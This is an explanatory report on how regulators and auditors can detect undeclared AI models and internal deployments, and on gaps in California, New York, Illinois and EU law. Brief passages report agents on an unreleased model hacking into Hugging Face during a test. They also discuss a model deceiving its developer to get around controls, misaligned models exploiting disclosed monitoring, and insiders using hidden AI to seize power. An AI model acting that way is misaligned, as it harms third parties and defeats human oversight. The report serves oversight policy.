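# Detecting Undisclosed Models and Projects at AI Developers

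## What overseers are shown and what can be missing

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their overseers are regulators, auditors and independent evaluators who are outside company management and have a duty or an agreement to check what the company does. An overseer usually starts from a declaration, which is the developer's own list of the models, uses or computers it has, and tests what is on that list.

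Good tests of every system on the list can show an overseer, for example, how well one of them finds security holes in software, but they prove nothing about a system missing from the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's AI work, notes that an overseer could have a perfect set of tests and still be unaware of hidden models that needed testing.

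How much an undisclosed model matters depends on the claim an overseer wants to make. An overseer who has seen nine of a company's ten models can say whether each of those nine scored below the danger limit, but cannot say that none of the company's models scores above it.

Overseers cannot fill this gap by watching the company's products either. A product on the market generates user complaints, researchers' analyses, press coverage and attention from competitors, which anyone can follow. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a system that stays inside the company produces none of these, and that information about it gets out only when the company chooses.

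### Models, checkpoints and computing power

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is the long computation that sets the weights, often on thousands of chips over several months. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Engineers can use a checkpoint as it is or train it further for a different purpose.

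One model name can cover several files that behave quite differently. Anthropic explains this in its system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The company took "snapshots" at various points in training and also had a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Unless otherwise noted, the test results in the card are for the final snapshot with safeguards on.

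The systems people use also include more than a model's weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model from an AI system, which adds things such as particular prompts and databases the model can search. These additions strongly affect what the system can do, so an overseer who tests the right weights without the same additions may misjudge the system's capabilities.

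The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Computing capacity is often given in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. In a cost estimate, Baker and colleagues take the H100's speed as 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents running continuously for 100 days could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, though real runs fall short of the peak speed.

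Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a prototype still under development, the system is doing real work. It can often do things that no customer's version can. For example, an internal research system might be able to run code on the company's servers and start training runs.

The usual definition of internal deployment covers only models used exclusively inside the company. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) count any model that does sensitive work there, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. They object that the usual definition leaves out models doing safety-critical jobs merely because outsiders also have access. The objection is fair, because a company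 may use a less restricted version of a public model internally.

### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything that belongs in it. Baker and colleagues base their scheme on this distinction, starting from a framework the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material.

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, checking correctness means checking the declared uses of computing power. The overseer confirms that the developer trained the model in the way and on the data it declared, and that the model has the properties the rules require. Checking completeness means ruling out undeclared uses. The overseer has to establish that all the work on known clusters (groups of AI chips under one owner's control) is accounted for, and that no other large clusters exist. If the declared uses comply and there are no undeclared uses,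 then everything complies. Baker and colleagues accept that nobody will reach certainty on each part, and suggest that an overseer might treat 90% confidence as enough.

Their notion of completeness, however, covers only computing on the scale of thousands of high-end chips working for several months. That is narrower than a complete list of models, because a developer could in principle account for every chip-hour of a training run and still leave out one of the checkpoints it produced.

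A company can also sign a list of its models that is complete that day and out of date within the month. Anthropic's published policy is that its periodic Risk Reports cover all its models at the time of publication. It gave staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. At that point, the most capable model in its latest Risk Report was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic describes as significantly less capable than Mythos Preview. This sequence need not have involved any false statement.

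### Four kinds of missing item

The smallest omission is a variant or checkpoint of a model the overseer already knows about, such as a helpful-only version, an earlier snapshot, a copy with extra training in one skill, or a distilled version (a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one). Even unmodified copies are hard to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that strict security could help, for instance by preventing weights from leaving one data centre, provided outsiders could verify the security and insiders could not bypass it.

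An internal-only deployment may also be missing. Some of these deployments are public knowledge. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) mentions "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant for Google's own engineers that the company trained on proprietary data. It also describes an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when its release was still months away. An undeclared deployment would look much like these, except that the company would not have announced it.

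A developer could also run an undeclared project on declared computers. The overseer knows about the data centre and has a description of the work done there, but the developer is using some of the chips for something else, perhaps to train a model that appears on no list. Baker and colleagues expect that hiding such a project could mean altering a legitimate one to provide cover, which would involve the legitimate project's staff in the concealment too.

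Finally, the developer may not declare the computers themselves. They could be in an unmentioned part of a known data centre, at a separate site, or spread over many locations.

These gaps can overlap. If a developer secretly trains a model on undeclared computers and staff then use it every day, the overseer doesn't know about the computers, the training run or the model.

Undeclared computers leave by far the largest physical trace, because high-end AI chips are specialised and sit in large buildings that draw a great deal of power. Many people would also have information about a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues list researchers, executives, construction crews, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and the company's finance, procurement and legal departments. For a hidden project on known computers, the list shrinks to the researchers, the managers who ordered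 the work, the staff who run the cluster, and anyone whose job is to fool the monitoring.

A stored variant or checkpoint leaves almost no trace. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and Baker and colleagues price a two-terabyte drive at $90. A model ten times that size would still fit on one. Running the model takes chips, but only a few if a handful of people use it. Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale use could fall within the error margins of power sensors, and that interviews and whistleblower schemes are unlikely to detect it reliably because it requires so few people. The evidence an internal deployment leaves therefore depends on its scale, and one that serves five engineers is far easier to hide than one that serves thousands.

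### Why models go undeclared

Most commonly, a model is undisclosed because it isn't yet ready for customers. After training ends, engineers usually still have to teach it to refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it affordable to run, and improve it at the tasks people will pay for. Meanwhile, the company's own staff can already use it. *Under the Radar*, an America First Policy Institute paper arguing for wider disclosure to the US government, estimates that as of early 2026 the undisclosed models at top companies were about two months ahead of the best public models in capability. The paper doesn't explain how it reached this figure, so the estimate is best treated as rough. The paper also says the gap is likely widening because companies now give some models to selected partners, such as cyber defenders, before releasing them to the public.

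The time that individual models spend in internal use before release varies a good deal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Mythos Preview. For GPT-5, the paper reports only that the evaluator METR had access three weeks before release, which doesn't establish how long OpenAI's staff had been using the model.

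Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues observe that competitors could learn about a new training run well before release from details of a company's internal models and how it divides its computing power. A company also has reason to guard a model that speeds up AI research, because selling access would give rivals the same help. These are good reasons to keep details from the public, but weaker reasons to keep them from an overseer who can maintain confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues propose giving regulators and auditors the details first and publishing a summary later.

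Fear of theft can similarly lead a developer to withhold information from overseers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) grants that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret gives some security through obscurity. Each additional person who knows about a model, including the overseer's staff, could leak that information. But METR's main argument is that merely storing a powerful model's weights puts the public at risk, because someone could steal them. The public therefore has an interest in how well the company guards the weights, whether or not the model is released.

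Some models may go unmentioned because the company's lawyers conclude that no duty applies. Legal duties differ in how much they cover inside a company, and some depend on undefined words, such as whether the company uses a model "extensively". The America First Policy Institute worries that a developer could avoid a testing scheme for upcoming releases by altering a model slightly, or by arguing that it has no plan to release that specific version. A company might believe in good faith that no duty applies, but it might also find that belief convenient because, as Charnock and colleagues admit, disclosing that a model works with little human supervision could attract unwelcome scrutiny.

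Poor record-keeping is probably another cause of omissions. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that engineers continuously retrain, split into new versions and connect to other systems, with no release date to mark where one system ends and another begins. A company that works this way may not have a complete list of its systems to give overseers.

The gravest possibility is deliberate concealment by people who want power. Stix and colleagues present a threat scenario in which a company could use internal AI to speed up its own research until it had gathered enormous power without anyone outside noticing. Charnock and colleagues raise the related concern that insiders might misuse highly capable internal systems with no outside check, citing 2025 work by Davidson and colleagues on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize power. If the insiders also hide the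 project from their own management, the executive who signs the declaration may be honest and still leave the project out.

Most unreleased models involve no wrongdoing. The America First Policy Institute, which wants them disclosed, calls them universal in the industry. Finding one tells an overseer only that the company is developing AI, which the overseer already knew. To show wrongdoing, the overseer also needs to establish that the company had a duty or agreement to declare the model, and needs some evidence of who knew about it and why it wasn't declared.

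### Treaty inspectors and domestic regulators

Much of the technical literature on this problem focuses on treaties between states. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, including a group that targets covert projects a party might run during an international agreement. Baker and colleagues want methods that work even against a state determined to conceal what it is doing, so they give much space to security features inside chips and devices that intercept traffic between chips. They must also consider how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

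A regulator overseeing a company in its own country faces a weaker opponent and may have better tools, such as the power to issue subpoenas (legal orders to produce documents or testify), question employees under legal protection, and seek penalties for false statements. A private evaluator working by agreement with the company typically has none of these powers and sees only what the agreement allows.

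Domestic overseers may also need to detect activity on a smaller scale. The treaty proposals mostly describe methods for detecting thousands of chips running for months, because that is the scale at which states might hide a major project. A domestic regulator may care just as much about a few employees running a version of a model without safeguards on a few machines, which methods designed for larger projects can miss.

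Legal powers do not remove the original difficulty either. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Their example is a proposed US federal law that would let regulators request code, data and model weights, but only from companies they already know to investigate. An overseer with a subpoena can partly avoid this problem by demanding a list of every model the company has trained since a given date. That list is still the company's own declaration, although lying in it carries a penalty.

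## What the law makes developers declare

None of the four main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to give officials a full list of its models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are state laws on "frontier" models, the industry's term for the most capable ones. The fourth is the European Union's AI Act, which has a voluntary Code of Practice describing how companies can comply. All four cover some models used only by a company's own staff, but mostly through risk assessments, incident reports and notices about particular models. A developer could therefore file everything on time and still have models that officials don't know about.

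In December 2026, only the Californian and European laws are in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the state duties in the table apply to large developers, which the statutes define by computing power and revenue.

| Law | Start | What the developer must declare | To whom, and when | Internal use | Power to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Public safety framework; public report on each new model at release; summaries of internal-use risk assessments; critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services: summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets; incidents within 15 days | Covered, through the framework and summaries | No audit, inspection or document demand in the Act; the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation |
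| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus a statement of the company's identity, owners and contacts | Office in the Department of Financial Services: summaries every three months or on a schedule it agrees to; incidents within 72 hours; statement every two years | Covered, as in California | No audit or inspection; the office can make rules, including on further reporting; the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million |
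| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security: summaries every three months or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours, also to the Attorney General; statement every year | Covered, as in California | An auditor hired by the developer sees internal material; officials get a redacted report; same maximum penalties as New York |
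| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Notice of each model above a computing threshold; under the Code, a safety framework, model reports and serious incidents | European Commission and its AI Office: notice within two weeks; model report when the model goes on the market; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Partly covered, and open to dispute | The Commission can demand information and evaluate models; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

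### California's summaries of internal risk

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to summarise for the Office of Emergency Services "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk of mass casualties or of more than a billion dollars in damage. The developer must send the summary every three months, unless it tells the office in writing that it has chosen another reasonable schedule. The office takes these summaries through an online portal. Its public page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives the statutory wording and no further instructions on what a summary should contain.

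That wording does not require the developer to name each model, give the date staff began using it, or attach the test results. A developer with five internal models could describe them together. Because the duty is to summarise assessments, a developer has nothing to send for a model it never assessed.

The law does put some limits on skipping assessments. The company must publish a framework that describes how it assesses the risks of internal use, and how it reviews those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also comply with that framework. If the framework requires an assessment of every new model and the company skips one, it has broken the law. But the company writes the framework, so it has considerable say over which models need assessing.

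The Office of Emergency Services has no power under the Act to inspect the company, order an audit or demand the full assessment behind a summary. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to send a required document, breaches its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt. It is unclear whether an accurate summary becomes misleading if it leaves out a model. The Attorney General could obtain internal documents as evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

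Few people will be able to notice an omission, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The office will publish an annual report from 2027, but that report covers safety incidents, not the summaries. A former employee who knew about an omitted model would have no way to find out that the summary left it out.

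### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's requirement to send internal-use summaries is nearly the same as California's. Unlike California's law, the final text published by the New York State Senate requires the state's new AI office to agree before a developer can move to a slower schedule.

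New York also makes large developers register. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified section of the Act, bars a company from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The duty therefore applies even to a company that has released nothing. The statement covers the company's names, offices, major owners and contact people, so the office can learn from it who is building frontier models but not which models they have built.

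The office could go further without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and a separate clause lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A rule requiring each company to list its frontier models seems to fit that wording, although a developer might challenge it. Illinois's agency has similar control over its disclosure form, but the Illinois law has no equivalent clause on additional reporting.

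The New York office is new and still small. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). Registration has since opened, and the state's Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

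New York's law also expressly allows the office to share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. The equivalent clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing would help officials check whether summaries are complete. If a company described a model to one state but left it out of its summary to another, they could ask why. Sharing wouldn't help them find a model that the company had left out everywhere.

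Of the three states, Illinois goes furthest in checking developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of this kind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it otherwise closely follows the California and New York laws.

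The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its duties on frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries, and must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. However, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

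An auditor checking whether the summaries are adequate has good reason to ask which models staff are using. The Act doesn't tell auditors to compile a list of models or search for undeclared systems, so much will depend on how each auditor interprets the job. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and the company's internal controls. It should therefore show whether the auditor asked for an inventory, unless the company has redacted that part. State officials also get the redacted version, within 30 days of the company receiving the report.

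### The EU's notices and the AI Office's powers

The AI Act comes closer to a register of models. It presumes that general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task, pose "systemic risk" if they are trained with more than a set amount of computation. Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that amount or learning that it will. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models. The list is incomplete by design because it leaves out models below the threshold, and it depends largely on companies sending their notices.

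Companies that sign the Code of Practice also give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, a safety framework and a detailed report on each model they put on the market. Kwon and Casper point out that the office receives the detailed report only when the model goes on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the office mainly sees reports of any serious incidents and the framework, which describes the company's processes at a high level.

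It is debatable whether the Act's duties apply to a model that only staff use, and a company could probably find a legal argument for delaying compliance. Kwon and Casper think the duties usually do apply. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model built into such a system as if it were on the market. The same recital exempts models used for some purely internal processes, but says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties.

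The EU's powers to check compliance are much stronger than those in the state laws. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's required documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. In either case, the Commission can request access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, including its source code. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use these powers and impose fines.

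A company can be fined for an incomplete answer as well as a false one, which matters when the concern is omission. A request must state its legal basis and purpose and specify the information required. The wording seems to allow the Commission to ask a known developer whether it has notified it of every model above the threshold. The power to evaluate models is harder to use for finding undisclosed ones, because officials have to know which model they want to examine.

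### A model finished in March and released in September

Suppose a large developer finishes a model in March 2027, lets staff use it from that month, and releases it worldwide in September. The model exceeds every computing threshold, and the developer operates in all three states. The example is set in 2027 so that the New York and Illinois laws are in effect.

In California, an official might learn about the model from the next quarterly summary, perhaps at the end of June, but only if the company has assessed the risks of using this model internally and identified it in the summary. The official might learn nothing new from a paragraph about "our internal models". The company might also have chosen a slower schedule that puts the next summary after September.

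The public report due at release is the first document that has to cover this model specifically. It must include the release date, the intended uses and summaries of the risk assessments. It doesn't have to include when the company finished the model or when staff began using it. So the official will be able to learn in September that the model exists, but may never learn that the company had been using it since March.

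New York's timetable is much the same, except that its office would have had to approve a slower schedule. The company's disclosure statement wouldn't change in March, because a new model doesn't alter the company's address, owners or contacts. Illinois would receive its own summaries during 2027, but audits start too late to reveal the model before this release. If the same events happened in 2028, an auditor working between March and September might find the model. State officials would still have to wait for the redacted report, which might not identify it.

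Under the EU's AI Act, an official could learn about the model much earlier. A company that accepts that the Act applies must send notice within two weeks of knowing that the training run will pass the threshold, which could be well before March if the run is planned months in advance. A company that believes the Act doesn't cover the model until it enters the European market might not send notice until shortly before September.

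If the company had signed the Code, the European official would at least get a fuller account at release. Charnock and colleagues quote the Code's requirement that a model report describe how the company has used the model, including in developing or evaluating other models. The report should reveal the internal use, though only after it has happened.

If the company cancels the September release, no routine document required by the state laws has to identify the model. The summaries could mention it or omit it indefinitely. An incident report might reveal it, but the laws define reportable incidents narrowly. Narayan writes that in July 2026, OpenAI agents gained internet access during a cybersecurity test and coordinated to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the agents were running on an unreleased research model. An event like that could be alarming without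 meeting the statutes' tests of death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining test is whether a model deceived its developer to get around controls, and applying it would require a judgment about exactly what the agents did.

### The gaps Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper's January 2026 study explains why these difficulties recur. They compared how the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law treat internal deployment, and found the same kind of weakness in all four. The Illinois law came later, so their comparison doesn't include its audits.

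Laws designed around products usually impose duties at release, so they can miss internal systems, which can move from experiment to daily use without being released. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention internal use, but neither defines the "extensive" use that requires a review.

Another problem is that companies assess systems at fixed times, while engineers keep changing them. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to more tools. By March the system may be able to do substantially more. If the company judges each change immaterial on its own, it has no duty to update its disclosures before the next scheduled summary. The EU Code is better suited to this problem because changes in capability trigger new assessments, but the company still judges whether a change is large enough.

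The most important gap for undeclared models is between what developers know and what regulators know, which produces the circular problem described earlier. To establish that the law applies to an internal system, a regulator needs to know what the system does and how much computation went into training it, but it can't demand those facts until it has established that the law applies.

New York's registration rule partly breaks this circle, because the state learns which companies to question, though not which systems to ask about. The circle also seems easier to break for the few famous frontier companies, since everyone already knows they train powerful models.

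Kwon and Casper contrast AI with industries where oversight starts earlier. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit trial protocols to regulators before and during testing. For AI, they discuss periodic access for inspectors, continuous records of changes to internal systems, and reports that include the underlying test data. They also consider making duties depend on a system's function, such as whether the company relies on it for important work. That would target the right systems, but regulators would have to rely on the company's description of what each system does. A threshold based on the total computation used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

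The federal bill in Kwon and Casper's comparison is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would lapse at the end of the current Congress, in early January 2027, unless Congress passed it by then. To check developers, the bill relies on a Department of Energy programme that could obtain code, training data and model weights for evaluation. Kwon and Casper think the duty to take part in this programme could cover a company that never releases its model, but the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A company could break the participation rule for years without being caught. A federal law could also displace some state duties, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Illinois will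 accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules include audits at least substantially equivalent to those it requires.

### What Charnock and colleagues would add

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues drew up 15 questions for developers about the models doing sensitive work inside the company, to try to fill in what the statutes leave vague. The questions cover how these models differ from public ones, what jobs they do, how long they run without human direction, who has access and what safeguards are in place. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly.

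Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a section in the document that accompanies a new model, because that document might cover the internal models that helped build the new product and miss others used for continuing research. If companies won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would put four subjects first: the worrying behaviour companies monitor for and how they would respond to it, the ways internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones, the safeguards, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

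Developers could object that this would take too much work. Charnock and colleagues reply that most of the work would come at the start, and that companies already run many of the relevant tests for public releases. This is plausible, but they didn't estimate the staff time or money required. Their 90-day rule could also be demanding if internal systems change as often as Kwon and Casper expect.

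Leaks are a more serious concern, because a detailed description of a company's monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only general or redacted accounts and sending the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators through secure channels. That works only if the recipient can protect the information, which is a lot to expect of an office that made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler.

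Their answer on trade secrets is similar. Companies could describe internal jobs in broad terms and report computing use as a proportion, without giving the number of chips. Where even a proportion would help competitors, only regulators or evaluators bound by confidentiality would see it. This seems a reasonable answer to the commercial objection. Charnock and colleagues concede that it would not remove a company's fear that the regulator itself will dislike what it reads, but any real oversight has to impose that risk.

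Checking whether a report is true is harder. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company could understate its risks, but think it has only a weak incentive to do so because others could later use the written record to expose the understatement. The risk of exposure deters a company most when it has made a claim about a model that outsiders eventually get to test, and less when it has never mentioned the model.

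Charnock and colleagues considered having companies disclose the total number of internal deployments, but gave it lower priority than questions about tasks, autonomy and monitoring. For finding undeclared models, that number should have higher priority. They expect that companies will have to build and reconcile an inventory of their internal models before they can answer the other questions. Giving that inventory to a regulator in confidence would add little work, and an auditor could then compare it with computing records and with what staff say they use.

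## How definitions and thresholds leave models undeclared

A developer has to declare a model only if the model fits the law's definitions. It can therefore file only true statements and still leave out a powerful model, because the training run was slightly too small, the company's revenue was too low, or nobody outside the company has used the model. Some of these gaps are deliberate, since legislators wanted to exempt small companies and ordinary research. Others come from words the laws leave undefined.

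The narrowest way to define which models a rule covers is to name them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the America First Policy Institute, a reportedly leaked copy of the department's letter covered those two models by name but not successors or equivalents. Some reports suggested that a successor finished training later that month, and a restriction worded that way would not have covered it. Laws on advanced AI mostly use thresholds instead of names.

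### Counting the computing power

The main threshold is training compute, measured in FLOP. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the three states' threshold definitions as "materially identical".

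Officials like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but the most suitable one at present. They offer two ways to calculate it. For many large language models, the total is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Alternatively, the developer can multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

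Suppose a developer trains a base model with 400 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. This stage uses 10,000 H100 chips for 70 days at 40% of their peak speed. The Commission puts each chip's peak at 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, about half the figure Baker and colleagues use, so this stage takes roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the model on specialised material.

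| Stage | FLOP in this stage | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.4 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |

Each stage falls below the American threshold, but together they exceed it by 4%. The state laws require the developer to count them together. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The finished model is therefore a frontier model, but the version saved after reinforcement learning, at 9.6 × 10^25, is not. A list of the company's frontier models could correctly leave that version out, even if staff use it every day and it performs almost as well as the finished model. In the EU, the base model alone is seven times the threshold.

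Estimation error can also leave a model undeclared. The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. California's definition specifies no estimation method or margin of error, and in the example above a 4% error would change the answer.

The EU guidelines are much more detailed than the state laws about which computing counts.

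| Computing used for | EU guidelines | State definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model behind a distilled one | Need not count | Not mentioned |
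| Training separate reward models, which score outputs | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is training material written by another model. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants the developer to count the computing for all 100, because finding the best ten required all of them. Under the state laws, a developer could reasonably argue that generating data is not part of a "training run".

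Distillation creates a larger gap. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model with a trillion weights, then has it write a trillion tokens of private training data for a smaller model. A model needs about a third as much computation to write a token as to train on one, so generating the data takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If training the smaller model takes another 6 × 10^24, its total under the EU's counting rules is 8 × 10^24. That is below the threshold, even though much of the smaller model's ability comes from a training run that used 30 times the threshold.

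Another passage in the guidelines supports the opposite reading. The Commission treats whatever a developer does to its own model after the start of the large base run as part of the same model, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. On that reading, the EU's duties for the large model would also cover smaller models distilled from it. The Commission doesn't explain how the two passages fit together. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

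The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopted California's definition of covered models instead. The definitions in the amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contain no distillation clause. A company's large model is still covered in New York, but a smaller model distilled from it may not be.

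### When a changed model is a new one

The EU has different rules for a model's original developer and for anyone else who modifies it. As a rule of thumb, an outside company becomes responsible for a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will reach this level only in exceptional circumstances.

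The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. The European Commission regards a model as the same model however much its developer retrains it. This is sensible for risk assessment, because the developer's duty to assess and reduce risks continues through every version, but it is less helpful to an official who wants to know which versions exist. The developer's notice must give the estimated amount of computing and explain the estimate, but it needn't list the snapshots, specialised copies or versions without safeguards that the developer makes later. The Commission could therefore have a complete register of models in the legal sense and still not know about most of the model files that the developer's staff can run.

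In the American states, a developer must publish a separate report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model. Each large developer describes in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it.

### Deployment, extensive use and research

Under the state laws, a company deploys a model only by making it available to a third party, so its entire workforce could use a model without triggering the public report required on deployment. Giving a model to an outsider mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment either. The version of the Illinois bill published by the Illinois General Assembly adds research to this exception. California's definitions do not specify who counts as a third party, which leaves some doubt about contractors and sister companies.

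The EU's equivalent of deployment is placing a model on the market, and the guidelines interpret this to cover more internal use. One of their examples is a model used only inside the company whose work is "essential" to something the company supplies to others, or affects people's rights in the Union. A model that runs a company's customer billing would seem to qualify. Whether a model that helps researchers design next year's model also qualifies depends on how directly its work must contribute to a product to count as "essential".

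The state laws don't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how many systems it connects to, or how far the company relies on its output. These readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. If 4,000 employees occasionally ask a model to tidy up their emails, many people use it but little depends on it. The company could rely far more on a model that only three researchers use, if it runs experiments around the clock and the next product depends on the results.

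This ambiguity has a limited effect because "extensively" applies only to the review before such use begins, not to the summaries sent to the state. But a developer that reads the word narrowly could skip the review, and might then have no assessment to summarise.

The EU's treatment of research models is also unclear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Yet the Commission expects a developer to estimate the computing power it will use before the main training run, and an estimate above the threshold already triggers the duty to notify. The guidelines partly reconcile these rules by referring, in their transitional provisions, to developers training a model "with a view to placing it on the market". The duty therefore depends on the company's intentions, which outsiders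 can't observe and which may change in good faith. A company might train a model purely as an experiment, find it useful, and never decide that the research has ended.

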